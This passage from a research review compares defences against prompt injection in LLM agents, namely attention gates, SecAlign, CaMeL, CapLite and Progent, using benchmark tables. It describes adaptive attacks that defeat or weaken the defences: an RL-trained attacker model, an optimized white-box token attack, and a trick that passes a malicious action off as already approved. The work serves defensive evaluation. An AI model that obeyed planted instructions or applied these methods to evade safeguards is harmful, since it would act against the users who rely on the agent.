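Shilov and colleagues therefore tested their gates with RL-Hammer, a black-box method that uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model as the attacker. The attacker rewrites a malicious goal and is rewarded when the target calls the tool named in that goal. The researchers trained separate attackers against the undefended model, the SecAlign version, the gated version and a commercial model, then tried each attacker on every target. The table gives the highest success rate on 100 new goals from the InjecAgent benchmark.

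| Target | Fixed attack | RL-Hammer | RL-Hammer, target reasons less |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, undefended | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0% | 85% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 0% | 10% | 36% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the highest rates were 99% undefended, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with gates.

The fixed attack showed no difference between the three versions of gpt-oss-20b. RL-Hammer did, but the 10% it measured for gates is probably an underestimate. The attacker trained against the gated model reached only 3%, less than the one trained against SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker had too few successes to learn from, since only 3.2% of its training attempts worked. When the target used less reasoning, 40% of the training attempts worked and the resulting attacker reached 36% on new goals.

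Attackers with the model's weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues started from a published attack, found by Claudini, that optimizes a string of added tokens. They had a language model rewrite the attack's code over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. On AgentDojo, the improved attack needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case to succeed on half the cases against the gated model, and about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ against either the undefended or the SecAlign version. On InjecAgent, the gated model took slightly more than three times as many operations to attack as the other two. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the attack succeeded on 90% of InjecAgent cases with gates, 95% undefended and 100% with SecAlign. Against this attacker, the gates mostly increased the computation needed to find the same failures.

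The published version of the attack, with the same budget, had succeeded on 2% of the InjecAgent cases against the gated model and 31% against the undefended one. Testing with that version alone would have suggested that the gates almost eliminated the problem. One of the 50 rounds also used a substitute gradient for the gates, a standard remedy for gradient masking, but that variant did not trigger the attacker's tool call in any of six trial cases.

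White-box attacks on Llama 3.3 70B take so much computation that Shilov and colleagues ran only 20 cases. The attack succeeded on 12 without a defence, 7 with gates and 6 with SecAlign, so the results give no evidence that gates beat SecAlign against white-box attacks on the larger model.

### What the gates do to ordinary work

Training at a higher learning rate makes either defence more secure but usually less useful. The table compares versions of gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. All figures come from tests with planted instructions. The last two rows come from an experiment without training, in which every attention head reduced the weight of untrusted text by the same factor.

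| Version | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| SecAlign, lower learning rate | 56.6% | 2.2% | 53.6% | 13.6% |
| SecAlign, higher learning rate | 30.8% | 1.3% | 46.8% | 4.6% |
| Learned gates, lower learning rate | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |
| Learned gates, higher learning rate | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
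| Same gate everywhere, about 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Same gate everywhere, about 0.1 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |

Learned gates did better than SecAlign on AgentDojo and about equally well on AgentDyn. The main results for gpt-oss-20b come from the version trained at the higher learning rate, which completed only 41.7% of AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack, compared with 58.3% for the undefended model. On Llama 3.3 70B, gates lowered the share of AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%.

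Gated models can still read untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues tested the headline version on the email task that ASIDE had failed. Its summaries covered every relevant email 89.0% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the undefended model.

Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. Shilov and colleagues switched on only the gates on that minority and asked the model to report any planted instructions in emails. It reported 28.2% of them, compared with 11.0% for the original model. With all the gates on, it reported 3.1%. The full defence therefore makes the model less likely to warn a user about an attack, which matters if the user might act on the same email.

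### Is it the gates or the small number of trained weights?

SecAlign changes far more weights than the gates do, and it harms performance more on tasks unlike its training data. On a hard multiple-choice test with five worked examples before each question, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.3%, the gated version 54.8% and the SecAlign version 16.1%. The SecAlign version often answered one of the worked examples instead of the question. In a conversation that began with Thai food, it was asked how to prepare "Chewy Chocolate Chip Cookies", a name supplied as data, and gave a recipe for pad thai.

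Shilov and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the change each defence makes to the model. Both defences were trained on single exchanges, and the researchers argue that the gates have less capacity than SecAlign's millions of weights to learn incidental patterns from that format.

Gated models have another advantage on such tests, because they stay close to the original model on any prompt without untrusted text. If every token has the same label, every attention weight is multiplied by the same gate, and the softmax cancels the effect. The cancellation isn't perfect because formatting tokens have their own label, but a gated model would probably stay close to the original even with many more gates. Good scores on multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence that training few weights preserved the model's abilities.

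The experiment with the same gate everywhere is more informative about security. It reduced attention to untrusted text by a fixed factor of about ten, without any training, and cut attack success on AgentDojo from 23.8% to 1.5%. Reducing attention is therefore enough to stop most fixed attacks. Learning a separate gate for each head recovered much of the lost usefulness, as the table shows.

That experiment does not explain the large gap between gates and SecAlign under RL-Hammer, because Shilov and colleagues did not run RL-Hammer against the fixed gates. SecAlign differs from the gates in both its mechanism and its number of trained weights, and it was trained for three passes through the data instead of one. Two more experiments would help separate the effects of these differences: training about 18,000 ordinary weights without gates, and training the gates together with SecAlign's 38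 million weights.

### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

Heads of Security also requires a separate attention weight for every earlier token, so it can't be applied directly to designs such as Mamba, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. Other defences don't change the model and instead use ordinary software to control what it can do.

The best-known example is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). As *ToolFence* (2026) describes it, one language model turns the user's request into a program, and a restricted interpreter runs it and tracks where each value came from. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and converts it into structured values, such as a date or an address. Planted text can make the second model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program.

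This separation makes some tasks harder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the first model has to write its program before it receives any tool output, so it needs a description of the output's format. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent finds during the task.

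CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a result reported by CaMeL's designers: with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the system used more than three times as many tokens. Many programs that the smaller models wrote would not run.

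Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which commits to a list of actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, before the agent reads any tool output. It carries out an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other details that determine the action's effect. It doesn't rely on the model to write its own security rules. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, as the design guarantees, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But CapLite completed only 28.1% of tasks, mostly because small models planned poorly.

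*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly generated attacks. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. They succeeded 17.5% of the time against a SecAlign model with 70 billion weights, the same rate as with no defence.

Outside enforcement is less secure when a language model writes the rules. Progent checks every tool call against a policy that a model writes and can later widen. It let through 676 of the 13,935 attacks in tests by Xu and colleagues. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tried to trick the policy-writing model by presenting the malicious action as already approved. This succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack on Progent and 25.8% with no defence. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. They tried only one hand-written attack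 on a model with 7 billion weights, so a stronger attacker might do better.

Controlling a model's actions also doesn't protect the text it writes. A planted instruction can slant a summary without a forbidden tool call, so CaMeL isn't designed to prevent this. Attention gates might reduce the risk, and a developer could use them inside a system such as CaMeL. Both defences still need correct labels for which text is trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, both will treat it as trusted.
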